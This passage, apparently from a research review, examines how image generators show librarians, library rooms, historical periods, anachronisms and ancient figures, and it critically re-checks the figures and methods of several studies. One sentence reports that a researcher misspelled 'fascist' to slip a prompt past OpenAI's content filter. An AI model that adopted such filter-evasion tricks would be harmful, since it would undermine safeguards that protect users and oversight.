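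Only one of the two, who has a background in library science, analysed the settings, so there is no such score for the rooms. She developed the categories as she coded. Common ones were an aisle between bookshelves, the reading room of a library or archive, and a general library space, meaning a vague setting that a viewer could take for a library. She coded some settings as the librarian's "house", meaning that the picture presented the library as the librarian's own domain.

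None of these categories covers the period of the building. Ito and Grimes mention the gothic rooms separately, when they discuss the pictures' style. They write that many pictures evoked "dark academia", an internet fashion that romanticises old universities, with tweed jackets, leather-bound books and dim lamps. It spread on social media around 2020, and many fans trace it to Donna Tartt's 1992 novel *The Secret History*. The generated pictures in this style combined bookshelves, gothic architecture and candlelit reading rooms with fantasy or science fiction. Some librarians appeared as oversized, almost mythical figures. The pictures rarely showed librarians teaching, working with the community or managing digital collections.

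The study gives no count of pictures with this look beyond "many", which could mean 30 or 70, and the discussion doesn't separate them by generator or by prompt. Dark academia is therefore a plausible default for librarians, but the study doesn't show that any of the three generators produces it more often than other settings, let alone in the 80% of pictures that Rassin and colleagues require for a default.

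### How far the book cover invited the candles

The book cover prompt probably accounts for some of the images' romantic style. Covers use dramatic light and strong symbols to attract buyers, and "quintessential" calls for something people will recognise at once. The instruction to "surprise me" also encourages something other than an ordinary branch library. But the prompt specifies an image based on libraries' services and their importance to the community, which should suggest a public library with people in it. It doesn't mention the past, gothic architecture or candles.

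The book cover easily explains the steampunk and fantasy elements, but it explains the old building less well, because a cover designer could just as well have drawn a striking modern library.

This prompt's share of the sample can be estimated from the published totals. Midjourney and Firefly return four pictures per request. Three prompts in two languages make six requests, or 24 Midjourney pictures, which matches the reported number. Firefly's two versions double that to 48, which also matches. These totals work only if the follow-up question is included, and Ito and Grimes confirm that both generators responded to it with more pictures instead of an explanation.

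| Prompt | Midjourney 7 | Firefly 3 | Firefly 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Book cover | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Request for an explanation | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

If this reconstruction is right, only a third of the pictures from these two companies came from the plain request, which produced a single batch of four for each version in each language. Another third came from a question about "this image", which is strange because the generator treats the question as a new prompt. The ChatGPT pictures can't be divided this way because ChatGPT returned one or two at a time.

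Ito and Grimes repeated prompts in ChatGPT but analysed only the original pictures because the results were so similar. This was reasonable for a study of themes, but it discarded the most useful evidence for measuring defaults.

The candles may not depend on the book cover. *Adorkable AI* (Ito and Grimes, 2025), an earlier working paper, describes a few DALL-E pictures made with English prompts in which the library was an old building with candles and a classical interior. The paper describes the prompts as gender-neutral requests for a person who works at a library and mentions no book cover, though it does not give the exact wording. Classical and gothic are separate architectural traditions, so the more persistent default may be an old-looking room rather than a gothic one.

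In the 2026 paper, Ito and Grimes found that Portuguese prompts gave more varied pictures, but this finding applies only to the people shown, because they did not compare the rooms in the same way. Portuguese prompts produced younger librarians, a more even balance of men and women, and more Black, Hispanic and racially ambiguous people. The working paper mentions one Portuguese-language picture that looked like a bookshop, but one picture is weak evidence of a difference in the rooms.

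### Men in one study, women in the other

The two studies differ on the most noticeable feature of the pictures, the librarian's sex.

| | Spennemann and Oddone | Ito and Grimes |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | ChatGPT with DALL-E | ChatGPT/DALL-E, Midjourney, Firefly |
| Setting in the prompt | Interior of a school, public or academic library | None in the plain request |
| Number of pictures | Several hundred | 94 |
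| Librarians | Men overrepresented in all types; 6% women in academic libraries | 69% women |
| Rooms | Larger from school to academic | Many gothic or candlelit, without a count |

In the United States, 82.5% of librarians were women in 2023. The figure of 6% for academic libraries is far below that, and the male default there is almost certainly false. Ito and Grimes treat the female majority in their images as a stereotype, but women are less common in those images than in the profession.

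The two studies may have reached different results because their requests were different. Asking for an academic library may make a generator draw someone who looks like a professor, while asking only for "a librarian" may produce the familiar woman with glasses and a cardigan. Differences between companies' generators cannot fully explain the results, because both studies used ChatGPT, and Ito and Grimes found more women than men in every system they tested.

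The image model may have changed too. Ito and Grimes used ChatGPT versions 4 and 5, and Spennemann dates the release of version 5 to August 2025, well after the switch from DALL-E, so some of the pictures labelled "ChatGPT/DALL-E" probably came from the newer image model.

Closely related image models can differ in how often they depict librarians as men. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 100 pictures of librarians with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models, using the same five prompt templates and random seeds for each version. Between 33% and 79% of the librarians were men, depending on the version. Gupta and Brown also list librarians among the jobs with a male majority in all four versions, which the 33% figure contradicts. The results vary too much between versions to support a general claim that AI draws librarians as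 either women or men.

Both studies report rooms that fit popular ideas of a library, but Spennemann and Oddone report their size, while Ito and Grimes report their style. Neither result confirms the other, because a huge university library can be made of concrete and a candlelit study can be tiny. Together, the studies therefore don't establish that the room is more stable than the person.

Some parts of the setting are probably more stable. The word "librarian" strongly implies books, and books usually imply shelves, but nothing in the English word determines the person's sex. Most generators will therefore show bookshelves. There is much less reason to expect them all to show pointed arches, and whether they do is still unknown. Two people could get a first answer by labelling fifty pictures from each of the three generators, all made with the plain request, and keeping each generator's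 results separate.

### Real libraries are seldom gothic and almost never candlelit

Old library buildings are common, but most do not look like dark academia. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie funded the best-known building programme, which produced about 2,500 libraries between 1883 and 1929, including nearly 1,700 in the United States and 660 in Britain and Ireland. Carnegie paid for the building, while the town had to provide the site and commit to running costs, usually 10% of the grant each year.

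Many Carnegie libraries have a classical front, with columns or a pediment around the door, but their interiors tend to be modest. From 1911, Carnegie's secretary James Bertram sent towns a leaflet that recommended a plain rectangular building with one main floor above a basement. The ceiling was to be 12 to 15 feet high, with windows set high enough to leave room for bookshelves underneath. An open plan let one librarian supervise the whole room from a central desk. Bertram wanted to avoid wasted space, which makes up most of a soaring gothic hall.

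The United States has roughly 17,000 public library buildings, counting branches. The country's Carnegie libraries, the most famous type of old American library, would make up only about a tenth of these even if all were still in use, and towns have demolished many or turned them into museums, offices and homes. Old library buildings as a whole may make up a larger share, since cities and other donors also built libraries before 1930.

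Gothic reading rooms are a more accurate stereotype for universities. Oxford has medieval ones, and American universities built imitations well into the twentieth century, including Yale's Sterling Memorial Library of 1931. After the Second World War, student numbers rose quickly and universities needed far more space for books. Architects turned to large, flexible floors with lower ceilings, steel shelving and fluorescent light. The University of Chicago's Regenstein Library and the main library at the University of California, San Diego, both from 1970, are massive buildings from the era of concrete architecture and look nothing like monasteries.

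From 1964 the American government helped pay to build public libraries, and many suburbs got a plain, single-storey branch with a car park. More recent showpieces, such as Seattle's Central Library (2004) and Helsinki's Oodi (2018), have glass walls, open floors and plenty of space for things other than books.

The candles are the least realistic detail, even for an old library, because librarians feared fire. Readers at Oxford's Bodleian Library still have to promise not to bring in or light a flame. Until it got electric lamps in 1879, the British Museum's reading room closed when daylight faded. A candlelit reading room is therefore a false default setting for a librarian.

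The base rate for the age of the buildings is less certain, because the annual federal survey of American public libraries records each branch's floor area but not the year it was built. Researchers could therefore check the size of ChatGPT's public libraries more easily than their age. They could also count computers, which nearly every American public library provides and which take less guesswork to score than the period of an imaginary building.

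## Past centuries and decades: engravings, paintings and black-and-white photographs

*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) tested three image models with prompts that named an ordinary activity and a period but no style. For the seventeenth century, one model made nearly every image an engraving, and the other two mostly made paintings. For the 1930s, all three mostly made black-and-white photographs.

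### Thirty thousand pictures from one template

Every prompt in their data set, HistVis, follows the template "A person [activity] in the [time period]". The researchers chose 100 activities that people have done in most periods, such as cooking dinner, praying, plowing a field and ironing clothes. They combined these with ten periods: the five centuries from the seventeenth to the twenty-first, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. Each model made ten pictures for every combination:

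100 activities × 10 periods × 3 models × 10 pictures = 30,000 pictures

Two of the models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), are successive members of the Stable Diffusion family. The third is FLUX.1 Schnell, from the German company Black Forest Labs. All three are openly available, so the researchers could run them without a chatbot rewriting the prompts.

To label the styles, the researchers trained a classifier on 6,400 pictures from WikiArt, an online art collection. The pictures were divided equally among drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs. They left an existing image-recognition model, DINOv2, unchanged and trained only a simple final layer that turns its output into one of the five styles. On 1,600 other WikiArt pictures, the classifier was right about 90% of the time, and it was weakest on drawings. Generated pictures may be harder to classify, because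 a glossy digital image doesn't clearly belong to any of the five styles.

WikiArt does not separate colour from black-and-white photographs. The researchers therefore calculated the colourfulness score used in the museum study, M, and relabelled any photograph scoring below 10 as monochrome.

Their main measure is the Visual Style Dominance score, the largest share that any one style holds among a model's pictures of a period:

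VSD(*m*, *t*) = maxₛ Pₘ(*s* | *t*)

Here *m* is the model, *t* the period and *s* a style. This is the same measure as the weight of the default, but with style in place of setting.

| Period | FLUX.1 | SD3 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | 0.88 painting | 0.86 painting | 0.93 engraving |
| 18th century | 0.84 painting | 0.79 painting | 0.89 engraving |
| 19th century | 0.58 painting | 0.64 painting | 0.61 engraving |
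| 20th century | 0.83 colour photograph | 0.66 colour photograph | 0.35 illustration (tie) |
| 21st century | 0.84 colour photograph | 0.94 colour photograph | 0.83 illustration |
| 1910s | 0.75 monochrome | 0.82 monochrome | 0.73 monochrome |
| 1930s | 0.77 monochrome | 0.79 monochrome | 0.73 monochrome |
| 1950s | 0.50 monochrome (tie) | 0.54 monochrome | 0.66 monochrome |
| 1970s | 0.91 colour photograph | 0.85 colour photograph | 0.33 colour photograph (tie) |
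| 1990s | 0.95 colour photograph | 0.96 colour photograph | 0.50 illustration |

SDXL drew 93% of its seventeenth-century scenes as engravings, while FLUX.1 drew 88% of the same scenes as paintings. By the 80% threshold of Rassin and colleagues, 14 of the 30 entries count as defaults. These results are strong because each entry covers a hundred different activities that have only the period in common.

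"Tie" marks entries where the top two styles are too close to separate once the researchers allow for the classifier's mistakes. SDXL has no clear top style for the twentieth century as a whole. Illustrations come first in the main results and monochrome photographs come first in an appendix, each with about a third of the pictures.

FLUX.1 and SD3 mostly produced colour photographs for the phrase "20th century", although both produced monochrome images for the 1910s and 1930s. A user who asks these models for an image of the twentieth century will mostly get one that looks like its last few decades.

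### Asking SDXL for photorealism

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić then tried to change the defaults of SDXL. They began the prompts with "A photorealistic image of" and added "black and white image" as a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain. Each time the model removes noise, it makes a separate prediction for the negative prompt, and the generator moves the picture away from that prediction.

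| Period | SDXL, standard prompt | SDXL, photorealism requested |
|---|---|---|
| 17th century | 0.93 engraving | 0.83 engraving |
| 18th century | 0.89 engraving | 0.80 engraving |
| 19th century | 0.61 engraving | 0.51 engraving |
| 20th century | 0.35 illustration (tie) | 0.82 illustration |
| 21st century | 0.83 illustration | 0.90 illustration |
| 1910s | 0.73 monochrome | 0.78 painting |
| 1930s | 0.73 monochrome | 0.51 painting |
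| 1950s | 0.66 monochrome | 0.82 illustration |
| 1970s | 0.33 colour photograph (tie) | 0.70 illustration |
| 1990s | 0.50 illustration | 0.56 illustration |

Requesting photorealism did not make colour photographs the main style for any period. Engravings fell by about ten percentage points in each of the first three centuries but remained the most common style. In the early decades, monochrome photographs gave way to paintings and illustrations. Colour photographs had narrowly led only in the 1970s, and the request put illustrations first there. The dominance score rose in six of the ten periods.

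The researchers conclude that the styles are persistent and that prompting alone does not easily remove them. That is fair for SDXL and this wording, but the twenty-first-century result makes it doubtful that the historical period is the cause. The web is full of colour photographs of people cooking and shopping this century, yet SDXL still produced 90% "illustrations" when asked for photorealism. Either the classifier labels SDXL's polished pictures as illustrations, or the wording works badly for every period.

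The wording could well be at fault, because people seldom caption a real photograph "photorealistic". They use the word for paintings and computer renderings that look like photographs, so it may have steered SDXL towards those. "A colour photograph of" would have been a better test. Trying the change on FLUX.1 and SD3, which readily make photographs of recent periods, would also have been useful.

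### Offert's argument about historical media

Offert (2023) described the pattern two years earlier, from a handful of examples, in *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*. He argues that image models tie each period to the media that recorded it. He deliberately exaggerates the point, writing that for these models the recent past is "literally black and white" and the distant past "actually made of marble".

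Offert's first example uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and texts in a shared mathematical space so that related ones lie close together. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both relied on CLIP to connect words with pictures. Offert used it to search the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York for "images of the Holocaust". Every result was a black-and-white photograph. Some document the Holocaust, while others only resemble photographs that do, including one from 1995 of several pairs of shoes.

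Offert then asked DALL-E 2 for "a color photo of a fascist parade, 1935", misspelling "fascist" to get past OpenAI's filter. The picture showed a mass rally with bright red flags against subdued sepia tones, the look of early Kodachrome slide film, which he had not mentioned. In further attempts with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, he needed a great many extra keywords to remove the period look.

Offert explains this by distinguishing two kinds of speculation. A model can easily do what he calls semantic speculation, which means combining things that have never been together, such as an astronaut and a horse on the moon. It has much more trouble with syntactic speculation, such as showing 1935 in a form that no surviving picture of 1935 has. He concludes that if models can show fascism only in the look of old film stock, their pictures suggest that it belongs safely to the past.

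HistVis supports the broad pattern with far more pictures. Monochrome photographs are the most common style for the 1910s, 1930s and 1950s in all three models, and photographs are not the most common style in any model for periods before the twentieth century. FLUX.1 split its 1950s images almost evenly between monochrome and colour, which fits the history well because photographers were moving from monochrome to colour at about that time.

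But the surviving media do not determine which style a model uses. Engravings and paintings both survive from the seventeenth century, and some models imitate one and some the other. Historical media also cannot explain why SDXL depicts the present in illustrations. Each model seems to have a house style, and this remains true of newer models. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that a classifier can tell apart the images of four recent open models, but could not attribute the differences to the training images or any other single cause.

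The nineteenth century looks at first like evidence against Offert. After paintings, the second most common style was colour photography, with 38% of FLUX.1's pictures and 31% of SD3's, although almost no colour photographs survive from that century. However, the cut-off for monochrome may be too low to catch sepia prints. A brownish pixel with red, green and blue values of 150, 120 and 90 has contrasts of 30 and 45, and a picture made entirely of such pixels scores

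M = 0.3 × √(30² + 45²) ≈ 16

This is above 10, so the picture would count as a colour photograph. If many of the "colour" photographs are sepia, they fit Offert's argument very well. The pictures are public, and a quick look through the two thousand nineteenth-century ones from FLUX.1 and SD3 would show whether they are sepia.

HistVis does not go back far enough to test the claim about marble. In *Bringing Rome to Life*, Ströbel, Guo and colleagues (2024) used DALL-E 3 to generate 600 pictures of two ancient Roman festivals without specifying a style. Some pictures looked lifelike, while others resembled Renaissance paintings or black-and-white pencil sketches. The researchers did not count the pictures in each style. The Renaissance look comes from artists who painted Rome more than a thousand years later, so a model's depiction of the past also includes later artists' ideas of a period.

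The surviving record is selective. DIZH's *Synthetic archives* (2025) summarises the work of the media scholar Roland Meyer, who describes the pictures used to train generative AI as an archive full of gaps, in which Western commercial images dominate.

### When a period style is an error

A prompt about the past can involve two dates, the date of the scene and the date of the picture. "A person cooking dinner in the 17th century" specifies only the date of the scene. A film director today would shoot that scene in colour, and a children's illustrator might use watercolour. Offert's prompt is more ambiguous, since "a color photo" with the date 1935 can easily mean a photograph taken in 1935. Kodak introduced Kodachrome that year, so a period look is a reasonable way to interpret his request, and perhaps the best.

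It makes sense for a model to render a scene from 1650 as an engraving, because its training pictures from that time include engravings and paintings but no photographs. Offert concedes that people, too, know the past only through its media and find it hard to imagine otherwise. But the web has plenty of modern colour pictures of earlier periods, such as film stills and photographs of costumed re-enactors, so a model's training pictures of the seventeenth century need not date from then.

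No one has counted how many training pictures of each kind are associated with the phrase "17th century", so there is no base rate to compare the models with. Engravings made up 93% of SDXL's images but at most 12% of FLUX.1's, since the other 88% were paintings. The two models therefore cannot both match the same base rate. If they were trained on broadly similar pictures of the century, at least one of them greatly exaggerates the style it produces most often.

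The error is clearest when the user has ruled the style out, as in the photorealism test. If the prompt doesn't specify a style, an engraving is a legitimate choice for one picture but a poor one for 93 out of 100. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić accept that a style is not a factual mistake, but they worry that such pictures reinforce fixed ideas of how the past is supposed to look. Black-and-white photographs pose a more practical risk, because a reader could mistake one for an archive picture.

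### Anachronisms: when the activity outweighs the period

A period default is a detail that the prompt left open and the model filled in based on the period named. An anachronism is the reverse, a modern object that the model added because of another part of the prompt, even though the period should have excluded it.

A generated image can imitate the photography of a period and still contain modern objects. Stjernholm, Eriksson and Mohammadi Norén (2025), in *On the Historical Gaze of Generative AI*, used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of Scandinavia in the 1930s. According to Malmö University's *AI produces stereotypical and anachronistic images when portraying the past*, a prompt for women talking on the phone produced believable black-and-white photographs of women in period clothes, holding mobile phones. The date seems to have determined the style and clothes, while "phone" produced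 the kind most common in recent pictures. Norwegian mountains also seem to have been a default setting, as they almost always appeared behind cyclists in Scandinavia. The study was exploratory, so it gives examples rather than rates.

HistVis does give rates. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić looked for anachronisms in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o read each prompt and listed modern things that might wrongly appear, about nine per prompt. For listening to music in the eighteenth century, one might be "audio devices".
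2. GPT-4o also wrote a yes-or-no question for each, such as whether the person is using headphones or a smartphone.
3. Three models that can read pictures (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL) answered each question for each picture, and the majority answer counted.
4. A program merged different names for the same thing, so that "audio device" and "digital audio device" became one entry.

They then calculated two measures for every object:

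Frequency = pictures that contain the object ÷ all the model's pictures of the period

Severity = pictures that contain the object ÷ cases in which GPT-4o had proposed it

"Severity" measures how reliably an object appears in the pictures for which GPT-4o proposed it, not how bad the mistake is, so the name is slightly misleading. Modern ironing equipment appeared in all ten of SD3's pictures of seventeenth-century ironing, seven of FLUX.1's and two of SDXL's, giving severities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2. Its frequency for SD3 is only 1%, because the other 990 pictures of that century were about something else. Modern clothing has a higher frequency but a much lower severity, because GPT-4o proposed it for nearly every prompt and about 3% of SD3's seventeenth-century pictures contained it.

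These percentages are four times the published ones. The paper lists 0.25% for SD3's ironing equipment, which would be two and a half pictures out of 1,000. The published figures make sense only as shares of 4,000 pictures, the total for four centuries. The detailed results also seem to contain a copying error, since 21 of the 28 rows for the eighteenth century are identical to those for the nineteenth for all three models. The seventeenth-century figures do not have this problem.

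Overall, SD3 had at least one anachronism in 15% of its pictures for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, in just over 20% for the nineteenth and in 25% for the 1930s. FLUX.1 stayed at 12–13% for the centuries. SDXL stayed below 5% for the centuries and between 3.3% and 6.4% for the decades.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić credit SDXL with the highest historical accuracy, but its low rate of anachronisms may be partly due to the engravings it produces. A model that imitates old prints will tend to copy what they contain, and small objects are harder to recognise in fine black lines. Comparing the models on paintings alone would help test this.

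A few of the prompts also encourage anachronisms. "A person communicating using a device" and "a person navigating using a device" suggest a phone to most modern readers, even when the prompt specifies an earlier century. "A person closing a register after a sale" presupposes a cash register, which did not exist in 1650. The prompts about ironing and listening to music are fairer tests, since neither activity requires a modern device.

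Settings can be anachronistic as well. In seven of FLUX.1's seventeenth-century pictures, the test found a modern gallery.

### How far to trust the count

To check the test against human judgment, the researchers asked online workers whether 1,800 pictures made by SD3 contained an anachronism. Three workers judged each picture. The majority vote of the three AI models agreed with the human answers 75% of the time, slightly more than GPT-4o alone at 72%.

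The agreement between people and the automated test is weaker support for the test than it seems. The researchers do not report how often people found anachronisms, but if it was in about a fifth of the pictures, as in the automated test, a program that always answered "no" would agree with them about 80% of the time. The researchers also discarded 3,360 of the 5,400 human answers because participants had failed control questions. With 2,040 answers left, at most 680 pictures can still have three, so for most pictures the human "majority" is one or two people.

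Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the same three AI models on a related task in a newer study, *AnachroBench*. They took 1,600 real photographs from 1870 to 1929 and inserted a modern object, such as a drone or a golf cart, into a copy of each. They asked each model whether the object was there and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period. The figures below cover only edited pictures in which the model or person had found the object.

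| Who answered | Edited scenes recognised as inconsistent with the period |
|---|---|
| People | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 22.8% |

Llama 3.2 was among the best at finding the objects and still accepted more than three-quarters of the scenes. This matters less for the headphones and smartphones in HistVis, where the question names the object and the model only has to find it, than for clothing and surroundings, where the model must know what was normal at the time. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić report that their three models disagreed mainly about clothing and surroundings. The counts of devices are therefore fairly believable, and the counts of modern clothing much less so.

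The total is more likely too low than too high, at least for objects, because GPT-4o's lists cannot cover everything and no model was asked about objects missing from them.

The reason periods mix in this way is less clear. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suggest that the image models do not cleanly separate periods internally. Yet *A Matter of Time* (2025) examined 37 models that connect pictures with text and found that they arrange pictures of objects in roughly chronological order. Both can be true, since an ordered timeline need not have sharp boundaries. Offert similarly writes that historical time, once encoded as space, has no gaps. *A Matter of Time* also left out clothing, the most common anachronism in HistVis.

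### Men, women and race, measured against an estimate

The last part of HistVis examines the sex and race of the people in the images. The researchers labelled them with a face classifier, then subtracted the shares that would be plausible for each activity and period from the shares in the images. SDXL drew 930 men and 70 women for the seventeenth century, while SD3 drew about 700 women and 300 men for the 1950s. White people were overrepresented in most activities. For art, FLUX.1 exceeded the plausible share of white people by an average of 68 percentage points.

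GPT-4o estimated the plausible shares. This is clear in the full paper, but the abstract of *Synthetic History* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, calls them "historically plausible baselines" without mentioning it. The researchers compared the estimates with real statistics for only three of the twenty groups of activities, from the nineteenth century onwards, and by continent instead of race. The average error was under five percentage points, but for Europe in the nineteenth century it was 17 points.

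GPT-4o was also instructed to consider the whole world and not to focus on a region such as Europe. That is a defensible reading of a prompt that names no country, but the size of the white majority depends on this choice. The face classifier is also a problem for early periods, because it was trained on photographs but used here to classify race in engravings. The lopsided sex ratios are more reliable evidence than the racial percentages.

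### Newer image models

No one appears to have repeated HistVis on the leading image generators of 2026. The nearest later test is *TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026), which gave five open models prompts that called for photorealistic pictures and included a date or another indication of time. The subjects included landscapes, maps and 71 demolished buildings, and the prompts for each building used dates before and after its demolition. Two people checked 500 of the pictures.

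None of the five models got the time right in more than 75% of pictures for any type of subject. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model in the test, had the best average, at 46%. FLUX.1-dev, a slower relative of the FLUX.1 version in HistVis, averaged 38% even though 87% of its pictures had no visible flaws, so good-looking pictures were not reliably accurate about history. The two checkers disagreed about whether to count a picture as flawed if it was not photorealistic. SDXL may therefore not be the only model that fails to produce photorealistic pictures on request, though the study does not identify which models made those pictures.

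Holtermann and colleagues tried to automate the checking but found no reliable method. The best program, GPT-5, scored 72 on a scale where random guessing gets about 48. Ströbel and colleagues had a similar problem with their pictures of Roman festivals, which GPT-4o rated more generously than history students did.

Commercial generators may behave differently because a chatbot can rewrite the prompt first. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 on a range of difficult requests, and the model's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. A good rewrite could replace "ironing clothes in the 17th century" with a description of a heavy iron heated at a fire, but a rewrite could equally add "in the style of an old engraving". Uppsala University's research project *Synthetic Pasts*, which runs until the end of 2028, plans to train open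 models as well as question them about history. Training them would let researchers see how the training pictures affect the result.

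## Neanderthals and ancient Greeks: tracing a default to its sources

Two research teams have tried to find out where image generators get their depictions of the distant past. Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, estimated which decade of research AI-generated Neanderthals most resemble. A team at the University of Reading looked for the films, games and paintings behind AI-generated figures from the ancient Mediterranean. Neither team had access to the training images, so both had to infer the sources from the generated images.

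### Four hundred pictures of a Neanderthal's day

Neanderthals are a good test case because scholars' view of them has changed so much. Early twentieth-century museum dioramas in New York and Chicago showed hunched, brutish figures. The stoop comes largely from the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule's description of a skeleton from La Chapelle-aux-Saints shortly before the First World War. In 1957 two anatomists pointed out that this man had severe arthritis, and that healthy Neanderthals stood upright. Archaeologists have since found evidence that Neanderthals used bone tools and plant fibres.

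Magnani and Clindaniel generated images with DALL-E 3 and text with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Their basic image prompt was "image depicting a day in the life of a neandertal, digital art". An expert version added "based on expert knowledge of neandertal behavior". They made 400 images, 200 with each prompt, and for half of each set they instructed the system not to rewrite the prompt. They also collected 200 one-paragraph descriptions of a Neanderthal's day, half of them after telling ChatGPT that it was an expert.

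When the system rewrote the prompt, it supplied much of the setting. One rewritten basic prompt mentions boulders, caves and "primitive shelters", and one expert prompt adds tundra and distant mammoths.

The researchers picked the most average image from each of the four groups. Muscular men dominate all four images. Most of the figures are hairy and slightly stooped, with brow ridges and jaws too extreme for a real Neanderthal. The objects, by contrast, are too modern. They include baskets, thatched dwellings with ladders, and even glass vessels and metal tools, which people did not make until tens of thousands of years after the Neanderthals died out. The expert prompt produced less archaic faces when the system was allowed to rewrite it.

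### Dating a picture by the nearest scholarship

To date the material, Magnani and Clindaniel compared it with 2,063 abstracts of scholarly works on Neanderthals, published between 1923 and 2023. The method has four steps:

1. CLIP, the model that Offert used to search a museum's collection, converts every image, generated text and abstract into a list of 512 numbers.
2. A program measures the distance between a generated item *a* and an abstract *b* as d = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|). The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction.
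3. The program averages these distances for each year of publication.
4. It takes the 20 closest years, a quarter of all the years with abstracts, and averages them to give the "age" of the material.

| Material | Number | Average of the closest years |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's descriptions | 200 | Early 1960s |
| Rewritten image prompts | 200 | Early 1970s |
| Images | 400 | Late 1980s to early 1990s |

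ScienceBlog's *When AI Dreams of Neanderthals, It's Still Stuck in the 1960s* dates the descriptions to about 1962 to 1964. The headline fits only the descriptions, because the images reflect a period about 25 years later.

The chatbot's rewriting of prompts made hardly any difference to the images. For the basic prompt, the average was 1985.55 with rewriting and 1987.4 without it. The image model therefore seems to produce much the same look without the chatbot.

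The method makes two doubtful assumptions, that closeness in CLIP's embedding space reflects the state of knowledge and that the average of the 20 closest years points to a real period. If ten of those years fell around 1925 and ten around 2015, the average would be 1970, even though the material might not resemble anything from that year.

The scale is also narrower than it looks. Even a picture that perfectly matched the newest research could score no higher than about 2013, the average of the last 20 years. A picture with no connection to any period would in effect be scored on 20 years drawn at random from the roughly 80 with abstracts. Those would average about 1973 if the years with abstracts were evenly spread over the century, and about 1983 if the gaps were all in the early decades. The images' scores of 1985 and 1987 are close to what chance could produce, so they are weak evidence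 that the images reflect the science of the 1980s.

The comparison may also be biased toward older years. In each of the study's topic groups, at least three-quarters of the abstracts are more recent than the latest average date for any AI material, so the early years must have far fewer abstracts each. An average of three abstracts is much more likely than an average of a hundred to be unusually close to the generated material by chance.

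The early 1960s result for the descriptions is harder to attribute to chance, but it may reflect writing style. ChatGPT wrote plain paragraphs about families, hunting and fire. A modern abstract about ancient DNA uses quite different language, even if its authors would agree with everything ChatGPT wrote. CLIP also processes only about the first 60 words of a text, so much of a typical abstract may not have affected the result.

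The rewritten prompts date to the early 1970s, but the images that DALL-E 3 made from them date to the mid-1980s or later. Some of that gap probably comes from comparing pictures with text, because CLIP tends to place the two in separate regions of its embedding space. The gap is therefore weak support for Magnani and Clindaniel's conclusion that the images reflect more up-to-date knowledge than the text. They also judged by eye that the bodies in the images resemble drawings from the early twentieth century.

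The researchers call the estimated age an "exploratory signal", which is fair. A control test would make it much more useful. They could run the same program on museum reconstructions from 1920, 1960 and 2010, and on a paragraph that a present-day specialist had written for children. If the program dated the specialist's paragraph to 1963, the result for ChatGPT would be weak evidence of outdated knowledge. The code is public, so others could run this test too.

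### Copyright and access to research

Magnani and Clindaniel attribute the outdated content mainly to limited access to scholarship. They had hoped to use complete articles, but could download only 378, most of them from 1927 or earlier. American works from 1927 entered the public domain in 2023, and later articles are often behind paywalls. Availability rises again for articles from the early 2000s, with the growth of open-access publishing. They expect AI companies to face similar limits, which would lead models to rely too much on old scholarship and on popular websites that repeat it.

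This explanation is plausible, but the results don't support it very well. Free articles are most plentiful before 1928 and after 2000, while the estimated dates fall between those periods. Averaging very old and very new sources could produce such dates, and listing the 20 closest years would show whether it did. The researchers also acknowledge that companies have used copyrighted material, so paywalls that limit archaeologists' access don't necessarily prevent companies from training on the articles.

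The explanation fits text better than pictures. Journal articles on stone tools or DNA seldom include paintings of Neanderthal families that an image model could learn from. The hairy bodies are more likely to come from photographs of dioramas, book illustrations and film stills. Clindaniel told ScienceBlog that making scholarly articles accessible to AI would improve its accuracy. That might well improve a chatbot's descriptions, but better pictures would probably require new, freely available reconstructions.

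### Films, games and paintings behind the ancient figures

The Reading project began after its leaders, Ross and Baines, noticed that AI-generated pictures of the ancient world seemed to borrow from modern media. They named this strand of their research "Gerard Butler with a Spear", after the star of *300*, a film about Spartans.

According to the University of Reading's *See How the Ancient Mediterranean is Distorted by Generative Image AI*, a team made 3,860 images with ten tools, including DALL-E 2 and 3, Midjourney, DreamStudio, Shutterstock AI and Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Copilot Designer also ran on DALL-E 3, so the tools did not represent ten independent image models. One team member then looked through the images for possible influences from ancient sources and modern media, and the team reports hundreds of links.

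The resulting exhibition opened in September 2024 with 18 comparisons. Most of them put an ancient object, an AI image and a later depiction side by side. The captions in the University of Reading's *Distorted History*, the online version, suggest these sources among others:

| Subject | Tool | Feature of the AI image | Suggested modern source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleopatra | Midjourney | Likeness of Elizabeth Taylor | The film *Cleopatra* (1963) |
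| Hades | DreamStudio | Blue fire | Disney's *Hercules* (1997) |
| Artemis | NightCafe | Horns | The video game *Hades* (2020) |
| Aphrodite | Shutterstock AI | Emerging from a shell | Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* |
| Erinyes (the Furies) | DALL-E Free | Red wings | A *Dungeons & Dragons* monster manual |
| Nike | Midjourney | Branded trainers | The sportswear company |

The scenery gets less attention. DALL-E 3 put a ruined city behind Hecuba, the queen of Troy. Her story could explain the ruins, because the Greeks sacked Troy, but the eighteenth-century drawing beside the image in the exhibition doesn't. An image of Andromeda, the princess chained to a rock, has a starry background, which the team traces to the constellation and galaxy of the same name.

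How convincing a match is depends on how likely the feature would be without the supposed source:

Strength of the evidence = P(feature | source in training) ÷ P(feature | source not in training)

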